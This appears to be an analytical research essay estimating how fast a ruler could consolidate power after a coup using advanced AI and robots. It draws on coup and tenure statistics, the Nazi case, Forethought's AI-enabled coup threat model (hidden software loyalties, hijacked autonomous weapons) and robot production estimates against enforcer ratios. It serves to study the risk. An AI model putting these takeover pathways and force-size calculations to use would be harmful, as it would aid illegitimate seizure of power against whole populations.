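# What could keep a regime's consolidation slow after a seizure of power, even with advanced AI

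## What a new ruler must do after taking power, and why AI might speed it up

A seizure of power occurs when a person or group takes control of a country's central government by illegitimate means. It can come from outside the government, as when army officers overthrow a president in a coup, or from within, as when an elected leader shuts the legislature and goes on ruling. Consolidation is the period that follows, and it lasts until no group inside the country could realistically remove the ruler. Its length matters because a seizure is easiest to undo during this period. Political scientists have studied both seizures and consolidation for decades, focusing mostly on soldiers, police files and party machines. More recently, some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI would cut consolidation from years to months or less, while sceptics have answered that much of the work would stay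 slow.

Consolidation usually has a clear start date but no clear end date. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which the ruler's allies can still threaten him with a coup, from established ones, in which he has gathered so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Consolidation ends roughly when a dictatorship is established in this sense and ordinary citizens can't bring the ruler down either. Observers often can't tell that a ruler has reached this point until years later.

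### The work that follows a seizure

A group that seizes power often does not take over the bureaucracy, courts, police and army, and people hired by the previous rulers go on running them. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses the term "seizure group" for the people who oust the old government and their organised supporters, without assuming that they also control these institutions. The group may also have no plan for governing. Historians quoted in the book describe the men who took Iraq in 1968 as having no clear idea of day-to-day administration, and the Sudanese plotters of 1958 as having made few plans for after their coup. Mauritania's officers carried out a swift and efficient coup in 2008 but had apparently not thought through who would sit on the new ruling council.

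Whoever they are, the new rulers face roughly six jobs:

1. Command the armed forces. The ruler needs enforcers (soldiers, police, guards and informers who will carry out orders against people), and he needs them to ignore orders from anyone else.
2. Discipline the officials who collect taxes, run courts and pay pensions, or replace them.
3. Find opponents and neutralise them, whether by prison, exile, bribery or fear. Finding them is a job in itself, since people who oppose a dictator have every reason to hide it.
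4. Keep the economy running. Above all this means keeping the essential workers at their posts, the people whose absence would quickly stop power, transport, food, health care, computing or the state's own payments.
5. Win recognition from foreign governments, which can trade, lend and sell spare parts, or refuse to.
6. Obtain obedience at a cost the regime can bear. A guard on every corner is expensive, so rulers also look for legitimacy, the belief among subjects or officials that the ruler has a right to be obeyed, apart from fear or reward.

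Svolik (2012) divides the dangers behind these jobs into those from the masses and those from the elites who share power with the dictator. He usually bargains with the elites, using money, office or influence to win the support of people powerful enough to threaten him.

Which job is hardest depends on who seized power. Geddes and colleagues point out that officers arrive with weapons and discipline but less practice at bargaining, while a party that turned an election victory into a dictatorship knows how to bargain and buy people off but has undisciplined activists. Its local officials may also bend a decision to their own benefit or not carry it out. This is an example of friction, meaning anything that makes a step of consolidation take time even when the ruler has decided on it and can pay for it.

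### Eighteen months in Germany

The Nazi consolidation of power in Germany between January 1933 and August 1934 is one of the fastest on record in a large industrial state. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. On 28 February, the day after a fire gutted the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, press and assembly and let the police hold people without charge. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote on 5 March. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding, parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without it. A law of 7 April allowed the government to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents from the civil service. Stormtroopers occupied the trade union offices on 2 May, and on 14 July the government made the Nazi party the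 only legal party.

That took five and a half months. Gaining control of the stormtroopers and the army took longer. The stormtroopers, the party's paramilitary force, had grown to about three million men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the regular army to 100,000. Their leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted his force to absorb the army, and the generals wanted him removed. Hitler left the dispute unresolved for almost a year. Then, from 30 June 1934, he had Röhm and scores of others killed. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, aged 86, Hitler took over the presidency, and the soldiers swore an oath to him by name that same day.

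The new ruler spent about two thirds of the eighteen months settling who commanded the armed forces and waiting for an old man to die. Better record-keeping would have done little to speed up either.

The case also counts against the sceptics. Hitler moved quickly with typewriters and card indexes because nearly everything he needed was already in place. The constitution contained emergency powers, the party had a mass membership, and most civil servants stayed in their posts and obeyed the new government. Where people comply, consolidation can be quick without any new technology, and eighteen months is already well short of "years". It is less clear that consolidation was complete in August 1934. Officers plotted to remove Hitler in 1938 and nearly killed him in July 1944. On a strict reading of "no domestic group could realistically remove the ruler", the army remained able to remove him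 for a long time and mostly chose not to try.

### How the risk of removal falls with time

Statistics on how long rulers last are a better guide to the usual pace of consolidation than one case picked for its speed. In *Time and Power in Africa*, Bienen and van de Walle (1989) studied how long African leaders stayed in power, using the methods actuaries apply to life expectancy. The risk of losing power fell the longer a leader had held it, and time in power was the best predictor of whether he would fall in a given period. The features of the country or the leader made little difference.

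Svolik's data on dictators from 1946 to 2008 have the same shape. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on them, gives a median time in office of three and a half years. If one leaves out the rulers who fell within a year, the median is six. Only about one in ten lasted twenty years or more. The manner of falling changes as well:

| Years in office when the ruler lost power | Share of those exits due to coups |
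|---|---|
| 1–5 | 78% |
| 6–10 | 74% |
| 11–15 | 52% |
| 25–30 | 12% |

These figures are shares of the rulers who lost power, so the 78% for the third year is not the risk of a coup that a ruler faced that year. They suggest that coups remain the main way rulers lose power for about a decade, after which death and other natural exits become the main way. McGovern also assembled a newer set of 149 authoritarian leaders who took office from 1990 onwards, 40 of whom lasted less than a year. The risk of losing power was greatest in the first few years and then declined steadily. It rose again around year 14 as illness and old age set in, though this is based on very few cases (four of seven exits).

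The falling curve may show consolidation, with each ruler growing safer year by year, but it can also appear when no ruler grows safer, because weak rulers tend to be removed first. Suppose that half of 100 new rulers are weak, with a 40% chance of removal every year, and half are strong, with a 5% chance. In the first year the group loses 22.5% of its members. By the start of the sixth year, about four weak rulers and 39 strong ones are left, and the group's annual risk is down to about 8%, although no individual ruler's risk has changed. Bienen and van de Walle's finding that leaders' particular features mattered little is some evidence against this explanation, at least for the features they could measure. McGovern makes a related complaint that Svolik's analysis is close to circular, because it tries to explain long tenures while using a ruler's time in office as a stand-in for accumulated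 power.

Even with these doubts, new dictators are in much more danger than old ones, and that danger has historically taken years rather than months to fall. We can't tell from the statistics how much of that time went on work that a ruler could have done faster with better tools.

### The case that AI would make it fast

The argument that AI could speed up consolidation starts with who does the six jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, begins by noting that even dictators rely on soldiers for military force, civil servants to run the government and a workforce for economic output. Each of these groups can refuse, stall or leak, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders has checked rulers throughout history.

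AI systems that could do the same work and answered to one person would remove the check. Robots and drones could replace soldiers, and software could replace officials. Software could also let a government use existing legal powers that it has never had the staff to exercise, for instance by enforcing minor laws selectively against opponents. Strikes would lose their force if AI workers could fill the gap. Once the ruler no longer needed the people who helped him into power, he could replace them too. Davidson and his co-authors think that very rapid AI progress might give the leading country such dominance that whoever seized it could end up controlling the rest of the world, in which case foreign recognition would hardly matter.

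AI could speed up consolidation because many copies could work at once and think quickly. The report estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain in their use of computation, companies could afford by 2030 to run millions or even billions of copies around the clock. Such systems might do a month's or a year's worth of thinking in a day. A ruler with exclusive access to them would also not repeat the mistake of the Iraqi and Sudanese officers, who had no plan for the morning after they took power. This seems right for some of the historical delay, which was plain disorganisation that a very good adviser could fix.

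But the stronger part of the argument is that AI could let a new ruler do without generals, rather than just bargain with them faster. If that is possible, the historical record is a much less useful guide, because the ruler would not need to settle the things that took Hitler a year.

The argument is mainly about seizing a state, which takes much less than holding one, and this limits what it implies about consolidation. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. A few battalions, human or robotic, can occupy a capital, but they can't police a hundred million people, run the ports and audit the tax offices.

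The other is timing. Most of the military routes in the report assume that the armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, under a legitimate government and probably under pressure from a foreign rival. The plotter then takes control of them through a flawed chain of command, a hidden loyalty built into the software, or hacking. Somebody else has done the slow building before the new ruler takes power, and he inherits the result much as Hitler inherited the Prussian police. Sceptical arguments about factories and installation apply fully only to a ruler who must build his machines after taking power. One route in the report involves a secret build-up from scratch, and it relies on AI compressing years of weapons research and manufacturing into months. Davidson and his co-authors themselves say that full automation won't happen overnight.

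All this concerns AI far beyond what existed when they wrote, as they say repeatedly. By late 2026 some of that gap has closed, mostly in cognitive work. The leading systems now carry out software and research tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, though people still set the goals and check much of the work. Machines that act in the physical world lag well behind, and no state runs an army or a police force without human staff. But states do have software for finding people. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six AI systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including a network of number-plate readers, police vans with live face recognition, and the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang to pick out suspects. They found the same enabling features in democracies and autocracies, in different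 combinations: officials use administrative records for policing and political punishment, and users disregard the rules that should keep human judgement in the loop. So AI already does part of the third job on the list, the search for opponents, though human officers still make the arrests.

### The sceptical claim: bottlenecks

A sceptic can accept nearly everything above about how intelligent AI might become and still argue that intelligence doesn't shorten some steps in consolidation. On this view, once the other steps have become quick, these determine how long consolidation takes.

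Computer engineers have a formula for this. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a program that the processors can share, and the rule that carries his name expresses the point:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the new technology can shorten, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose consolidation would take 36 months without AI, and AI makes 40% of the work a hundred times faster. The remaining 60% still takes 21.6 months, while the accelerated part falls from 14.4 months to about four days. The total is 21.7 months, so consolidation is only about 1.7 times faster overall.

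| Share AI can shorten (p) | Months left if that share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.0 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| 80% | 10.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The figures change little across a row after the first column, but they change a great deal down each column. With a hundredfold speed-up, AI would have to shorten about 84% of the work to bring 36 months below six, and about 93% to bring it below three. The two camps therefore disagree much more about p, the share of the work AI can shorten, than about s, the speed-up on that share. Showing that AI thinks a thousand times faster than a general matters little if the time is spent on something other than thinking.

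People who expect fast AI progress accept the general principle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, but it also describes "asymmetric acceleration". Technology speeds up, but people, their conversations and their learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. Its example is the US approval of a Covid vaccine, where a key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

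That illustration fits a dictator badly, because a ruler who has just abolished the constitution can quickly abolish a notice period too. Delays that exist only because a rule requires them are the least likely to slow someone who has stopped obeying rules. The sceptic has to rely on delays that no decree can waive, such as waiting for concrete to set, for parts to arrive from abroad, or for a colonel to make up his mind.

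A weakness of Amdahl's formula here is that it assumes the list of steps stays the same and only their speed changes. Forethought argues that AI would remove steps, since a ruler with robot soldiers can skip the months of winning over human ones. The formula can accommodate this by treating a skipped step as instant, but p then depends on whether the substitute does the whole job and how long it takes to put in place. If a robot army takes two years to build, for example, the ruler still faces a delay.

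Delays that overlap shouldn't be added together, because jobs done at the same time are finished when the slowest one is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new ruler needs 12 months to join up the government's records, 18 to reach a settlement with the generals and 24 to train a new police force. If he starts all three on the first day, he finishes in 24 months, not 54. If AI cuts the records work to one month, he still finishes in 24. If AI cuts the police training to six months, he finishes in 18, because the settlement with the generals still takes that long.

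The time saved also depends on the order of the work. Suppose the new police can't begin until the records are ready, because the records show which recruits to trust. The two jobs then take 36 months in sequence, and the improvement in record-keeping that saved no time in the previous example now saves eleven months. A delay slows consolidation only if it lies on the longest such chain of dependent jobs. A sceptic therefore needs to show only that one chain the ruler can't do without will stay long, while anyone arguing that consolidation will be fast has to show that all of them can be shortened.

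## How fast robots and drones could be built

A ruler who wants to replace soldiers and police with machines first needs someone to build them. Software can run on a million computers within hours of its release, but every robot needs its own motors, gears and battery, and has to be assembled in a factory. If building is slow, the time needed to finish a series of jobs that each depend on the one before could determine how long consolidation takes, however good the AI is.

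The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that buyers wanted as many as they could get and money was no obstacle. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly set aside robots that build robots, and they don't model a superhuman AI in charge.

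### Output in 2025

Denain and Rivière start with what the world already makes and the doubling time of each kind of robot, which is how long its yearly output takes to double.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
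| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is unreliable, because going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, since the machines could do little useful work. Extending the trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids, a number Denain and Rivière treat as speculative. They trust the quadruped trend more. Companies buy four-legged robots for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, with the cheapest models at about $1,600.

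### Five counts for the first half of 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids the industry has shipped since then. At least five organisations have published counts for January to June 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 (GDN Online, 2026). Two market research companies, Counterpoint Research (2026) and IDC, counted over 22,000 and nearly 25,000 respectively (for IDC, see Koetsier, 2026).

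Two Chinese industry bodies give higher figures for Chinese makers alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 claims over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

The three research firms also give figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese. Subtracting these from each total shows where much of the disagreement lies:

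| Who counted | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | 9,700 | 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | 8,600 | 5,000 | about 11,400 |

IDC counts more than twice as many robots from small makers as the other two do. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to the Global Times (2026), so a total depends heavily on how many of them it includes and how it defines a humanoid. Even with the highest counts for AgiBot and Unitree, the figure of 40,000 would require the small makers to have shipped over 23,000 robots between them, which is possible but hard to check. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) points out that the committee did not disclose how it counted, and warns against comparing its figure with the 14,400 that an earlier report gave for China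 in all of 2025.

Companies can also define "shipped" differently. In its listing prospectus, Unitree reported that in 2025 it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. It built about 10% more than it sold, a gap too small to explain a factor of two.

Counterpoint has since put humanoid shipments from July to September above 16,000 and the total for 2026 so far above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report from early December. For the whole year, Counterpoint had forecast over 50,000, and Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000. Counterpoint's figure for 2025 was 16,000, so 50,000 would mean a doubling time of a little over seven months, slightly slower than the trend Denain and Rivière found. On any of the counts, the world makes tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so the disputes over counting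 matter little for a ruler who needs hundreds of thousands.

Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. IDC puts their share of shipments in the first half of 2026 at 95%, and Smart Analytics Global puts it at over 97%. A year earlier it was around 85%, according to Barclays research cited by Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports an estimate from the research firm Omdia that American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025.

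### Growth in past emergencies

Current trends reflect ordinary demand. To see how fast production could grow in an emergency, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which war suddenly raised demand for complicated goods. They compared yearly growth in output before and after the shock, using a multiplier where 2 means that output doubled every year. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. If m is the yearly multiplier, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln m.

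| Case | Yearly multiplier before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
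| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and that producers can keep up the faster pace for years as long as the demand lasts. For quadrupeds, a doubling time of ten months means that output multiplies by about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2, and by 2.2 gives 5.1, which correspond to doubling times of about seven and five months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as drones and robotic arms.

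Six cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Denain and Rivière say it's unclear whether they are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. A machine that can replace a manual worker would be worth far more to buyers than artillery shells, so it could attract more money and effort. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, which a commercial boom can't do. A new dictator can give such orders too, so the wartime cases fit him fairly well in this respect. However, he can give them only to factories in his own country, and the United States had an enormous car industry to convert in 1941. Progress took longer where there was no industry to convert. American synthetic rubber has the highest multiplier in the table, yet the country still needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with government funding.

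### How long a factory takes

A multiplier doesn't show how growth is spread over the years. For robots, growth would be slow in the first year, because output can't rise much above its existing trend until new factories open. Most of the work of opening a factory comes after the building is up, when engineers have to install and test precision equipment, work out the production process and train the staff.

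Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new plant in China takes six to nine months when money is not a constraint, though ten to twelve is more usual there. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker, taking six to ten months in the United States. Ford, for example, converted its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

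Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is a test of how quickly a car factory can switch to making humanoid robots. Tesla removed the old car lines in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian-language news report. By October 2026 it had installed most of a new line for its Optimus humanoid. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that "early production" has begun and that the line could make a million robots a year. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would probably take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, and engineers still have about 10,000 components and production parts to get right. Even on that schedule, reaching full output would take about eight times as long as removing the old lines.

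Tesla has not published how many robots its Optimus line has made, as Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) notes, and it expects to deliver the first ones to outside customers only around the end of 2027. By then Musk wants to be building 20,000 a week, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), although he also said that the design still needs work before the robot can run for long periods without repairs. Tesla is building a second, larger plant in Texas. The other big American plan is much smaller. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, wants capacity for 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, according to a Korea JoongAng Daily article on the American ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids.

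The number of factories needed is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Denain and Rivière estimate, based on a plant run by the American company Agility Robotics, that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, which is close to a car plant's output per square foot. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet (ten square kilometres), or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. These would need 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. Most of the jobs need no rare skills, and staff could train during construction. Making two million humanoids a year would take four such plants and 8,000 to 24,000 staff. Any large industrial country could find that many people, but it couldn't have the plants running within a month.

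### Why gearboxes set the limit

New factories need parts to assemble. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each main robot component by the number that one robot needs. The result is the maximum number of robots the world could build in a year if every unit of that component went into robots.

Cameras, batteries, bearings, wiring and simple motion sensors don't come close to limiting production. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes. The ceilings for the scarcer parts are much lower:

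| Component | Humanoids per year | Quadrupeds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
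| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

A reducer is a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, while a knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. The reducer trades speed for force. If the joint turns a hundred times slower than the motor, it gets a hundred times the force, minus losses to friction. A humanoid needs a reducer at every major joint, or 20 to 40 in all, depending on the design. Planetary reducers carry the heavy loads, for instance at the thighs; cycloidal reducers are common in elbows; and strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

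The lowest ceiling is about 500,000 humanoids a year, set by the supply of reducers. The world makes about three million planetary reducers of this precision a year, and the humanoid that Denain and Rivière describe uses six. It also uses four cycloidal reducers, of which the world makes about two million a year, so both parts give the same limit. That is some 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so production has not reached it yet. But if the Fremont line ever runs at its full rate, it alone would need twice the world's present supply of these reducers, assuming that Optimus has similar joints.

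The ceiling could be higher than it looks because suppliers can expand reducer production. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, whereas computer chips need nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are close to the robot makers, accept low margins and are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and could rise ten to thirtyfold if demand exploded. But other industries also need reducers and won't all give them up, and more dexterous robots need more of them. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other makers follow, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers as in the calculation. A ruler might not need dexterous robots, though, if he only wants them to stand at checkpoints.

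### Projections for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and ask what yearly production rate the world could reach three years later. For humanoids and quadrupeds, building capacity would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of production at full speed.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Close to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
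| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Wartime multipliers alone would give an estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoids, but the shortage of factories and gearboxes lowers it considerably. The shortage limits drones much less because they need few precision parts. Makers supplying the war in Ukraine started from small workshops and reached over two million drones a year.

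Market researchers expect far fewer humanoids in 2030, because they assume no sudden jump in what the machines can do. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 that year. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast over 510,000, and by October IDC had raised the figure to more than 750,000. An increase of almost half within six months suggests that the number is very uncertain. Denain and Rivière's starting point, output of about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, at least looks reasonable. Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter of 2026 amounts to 64,000 a year, so output would have to double only every ten months to reach 200,000 in time.

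### Two million enforcers

These rates are hard to interpret without an estimate of how many machines a ruler needs. Military planners use a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, a hypothetical country of 100 million people (the "example country" from here on) would need two million enforcers.

The rule goes back to Quinlivan (1995), *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, an article about how many troops an outside power needs to restore order in a collapsing state. Quinlivan argued that the force should grow with the population, because the troops have to protect and control all of it, and that the number of guerrillas matters little. For each past operation he examined, he divided the total number of soldiers and police by the number of inhabitants. The last column applies some of his ratios to the example country.

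| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | In the example country |
|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 220,000 |
| Ordinary police in the United States | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab | 5.7 | 570,000 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 660,000 |
| British forces in Malaya, 1952, and in Northern Ireland | about 20 | 2,000,000 |

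The figure of 20 per 1,000 is the top of Quinlivan's range and comes from two long British campaigns against armed insurgents. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and did not claim that they all ended in success. A later U.S. Army and Marine Corps field manual mentions the same figure as a common minimum for fighting an insurgency, but cautions that no fixed ratio of troops to enemy fighters ensures success.

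Quinlivan's conclusions rested on just 13 cases, as the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out, and similar studies also had small samples. Later studies differ on how much numbers matter. *The Myth of Force Ratios as core to COIN* (2012), a blog post, cites two results that are hard to reconcile. In a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a force ratio of 20 per 1,000 gave a 54% chance of success and 40 per 1,000 gave 83%. A Harvard study found that going from 5 to 80 per 1,000 raised the chance by less than 15 percentage points. Another problem is that the ratios record how many troops governments chose to send, which may be more or fewer than they needed.

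Another objection is that a dictator is not a foreign peacekeeper. He may face no insurgency, and he can be far more brutal than the British were in Belfast. In Quinlivan's Punjab case, Indian forces were accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Quinlivan observed that even so harsh a campaign needed large numbers, but the Indian forces used less than a third of the British ratio. Two million is best read as a figure for a country that resists hard and for a long time.

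The world shipped perhaps 50,000 humanoids in 2026. At that rate, building two million would take 40 years. Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Building two million would then take 8 to 16 months if every humanoid in the world went to the example country, or seven to thirteen years if a tenth of them did.

These figures are based on one machine per person, which overstates the number needed because Quinlivan's ratios include people who are off duty. If every enforcer works one eight-hour shift a day, only a third of the two million, about 667,000, are on duty at any moment, and that many machines could replace the whole force if they worked all three shifts. But machines also need time for charging and repairs. If a third of them are out of service at any time, the ruler needs a million.

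| What the machines replace | Machines needed | At 50,000 a year | At 1.5 million a year | At 3 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million enforcers, one for one | 2,000,000 | 40 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| The same, three shifts, a third out of service | 1,000,000 | 20 years | 8 months | 4 months |
| The same, three shifts, never out of service | 667,000 | 13 years | 5 months | 3 months |
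| A force at the US police ratio, one for one | 230,000 | 5 years | 2 months | 1 month |

The last two columns apply only to a ruler who seizes power after the expansion is over. One who seizes it at the start also has to wait for the factories to be built. Suppose world output grows smoothly from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030. Total production since the end of 2027 then reaches two million after about two and a half years. It takes three years if output grows to only 1.5 million a year, and still takes two if output grows to 10 million, because most of the wait falls in the early period when there are few factories. A ruler who needs only one million machines would wait between one and a half and a little over two years. Assuming smooth growth probably understates the wait, because much of the first year is spent on construction.

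The time needed to build robots seems to be a strong reason to expect slow consolidation. If a ruler started from scratch and needed millions of robots, manufacturing alone would take about two years, even if the whole world worked for him.

### Whether a ruler needs that many

Much of that case depends on the robots being humanoid. The world made 16 million drones in 2025, so making two million at that rate would take about six and a half weeks. Many of those drones are presumably for hobbyists or photography, but the drone makers supplying Ukraine produced millions of weapons without purpose-built factories. Drones can replace only part of what a police officer does, because they can follow or kill a person but can't search a flat or put somebody in a cell. Quadrupeds fall somewhere between drones and humanoids. Two million quadrupeds would have taken about 25 years to make at the 2025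 rate, but would take only two or three months at the 8 to 15 million a year that Denain and Rivière think likely by the end of 2030.

A new ruler also usually starts with some forces. Suppose that the example country has police at the American ratio, 230,000 of them, and an army of 300,000 (an invented figure). He then has 530,000 armed people, close to the Punjab ratio, before he buys any robots. He can't be certain that they will obey, but he needs machines only in the posts where he doubts it. If he distrusts one in ten, he needs 53,000 machines, about the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026. If he distrusts nearly all of them, he again needs hundreds of thousands and has to wait for the factories to build them.

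The usurper could also secure the capital first and work outwards. Quinlivan argued that an intervening force has to bring the capital under visible control quickly or lose credibility, and this seems at least as true of a usurper. A capital of ten million people would need 200,000 enforcers at the full British ratio. Building that many humanoids would take four years at the 2026 rate, but only one to two months at the rates Denain and Rivière expect by the end of 2030.

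The smallest force that might be worth having is a guard against coups. If a few battalions can carry out a coup, a few that can't be bribed or persuaded might be enough to stop one. The world's factories could build three thousand humanoids in about three weeks at the 2026 rate, and AgiBot alone shipped around three times that many in six months. Such a guard couldn't police the provinces or hold out for long against a determined armoured division. But it might get the ruler through the most dangerous years while human police did everything else, and in that case production would hardly delay him. The humanoids on sale in 2026 can't fight, however, and that would be a harder problem than building enough of them.

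## What it takes to put robots and sensors to work as enforcers

Even if robots could fight, they couldn't protect a ruler from a coup until people had decided where to station them, charged them, connected them to a network, loaded maps of the area, linked them to the officers who answer emergencies, and trained operators and mechanics. Police forces in China, the United States and elsewhere did some of this in 2026 with small numbers of robots. The robots took over some watching and warning, while officers still did nearly all the work that involved physically handling people.

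### From delivery to duty

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, was near the start of this process in late 2026. It wants Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that climbs stairs and carries cameras and gas sensors. *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that the agency posted a market-research notice on 28 August that did not guarantee an order. A government funding document put the cost at up to $2 million, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). ICE has since committed $1.3 million to buy four robots with accessories within six months, or $325,000 per robot, according to contracting records found by Scripps News (*New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*). ICE hasn't said where it will use them or what training its agents will get.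 A dictator could sign the contract immediately, without a notice, but his officers would still have to learn to use the machines.

Battery life is an early constraint on where a robot can work. The robot dog Spot runs for about an hour and a half on one battery and drones for 20 to 30 minutes, according to a Massachusetts police operator quoted in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). If a drone flies for 25 minutes and takes an hour to recharge, keeping one in the air around the clock takes four drones. Suppose, for illustration, that a walking robot has to charge for as long as it works, so every post needs two. To keep 667,000 machines on duty, enough to replace the example country's two million enforcers working in shifts, the ruler would need 1.3 million even if none ever broke down. Swapping batteries would remove most of the wait, but would require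 people or other machines to do the swapping.

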